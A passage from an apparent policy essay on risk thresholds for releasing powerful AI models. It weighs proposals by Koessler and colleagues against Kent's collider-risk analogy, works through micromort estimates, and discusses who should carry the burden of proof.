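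Koessler and colleagues also note that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the figures, or that companies ask different outside experts about each step toward a disaster, so that no expert can easily steer the overall estimate.

On the other side, companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model. Without a stated limit, they can look at the estimate first and then decide it is acceptable. Kent likewise concludes from the collider case that society should agree on limits well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it should take part in the debate.

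An imprecise estimate can also be good enough to show whether a risk exceeds a limit, if the two are far apart. The lowest of the expert panel's median estimates discussed earlier implied a risk of about 20 micromorts a year. Even if that is ten times too high, the actual risk exceeds the copied limit. The same estimate is far below Jones's limit of 1.7 percent a year, so the choice of limit matters more here than the error in the estimate.

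The burden of proof matters just as much. Companies probably couldn't release any powerful model if they had to prove that it met a limit of 1 in 1,000,000, and critics probably couldn't stop one if they had to prove that it exceeded the limit. Koessler and colleagues would avoid both results by using the limit to inform decisions without settling them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This seems sensible while the estimates are so poor, but it gives people much less protection than they would expect from a "limit", because a company could complete all of these steps and still release the model.
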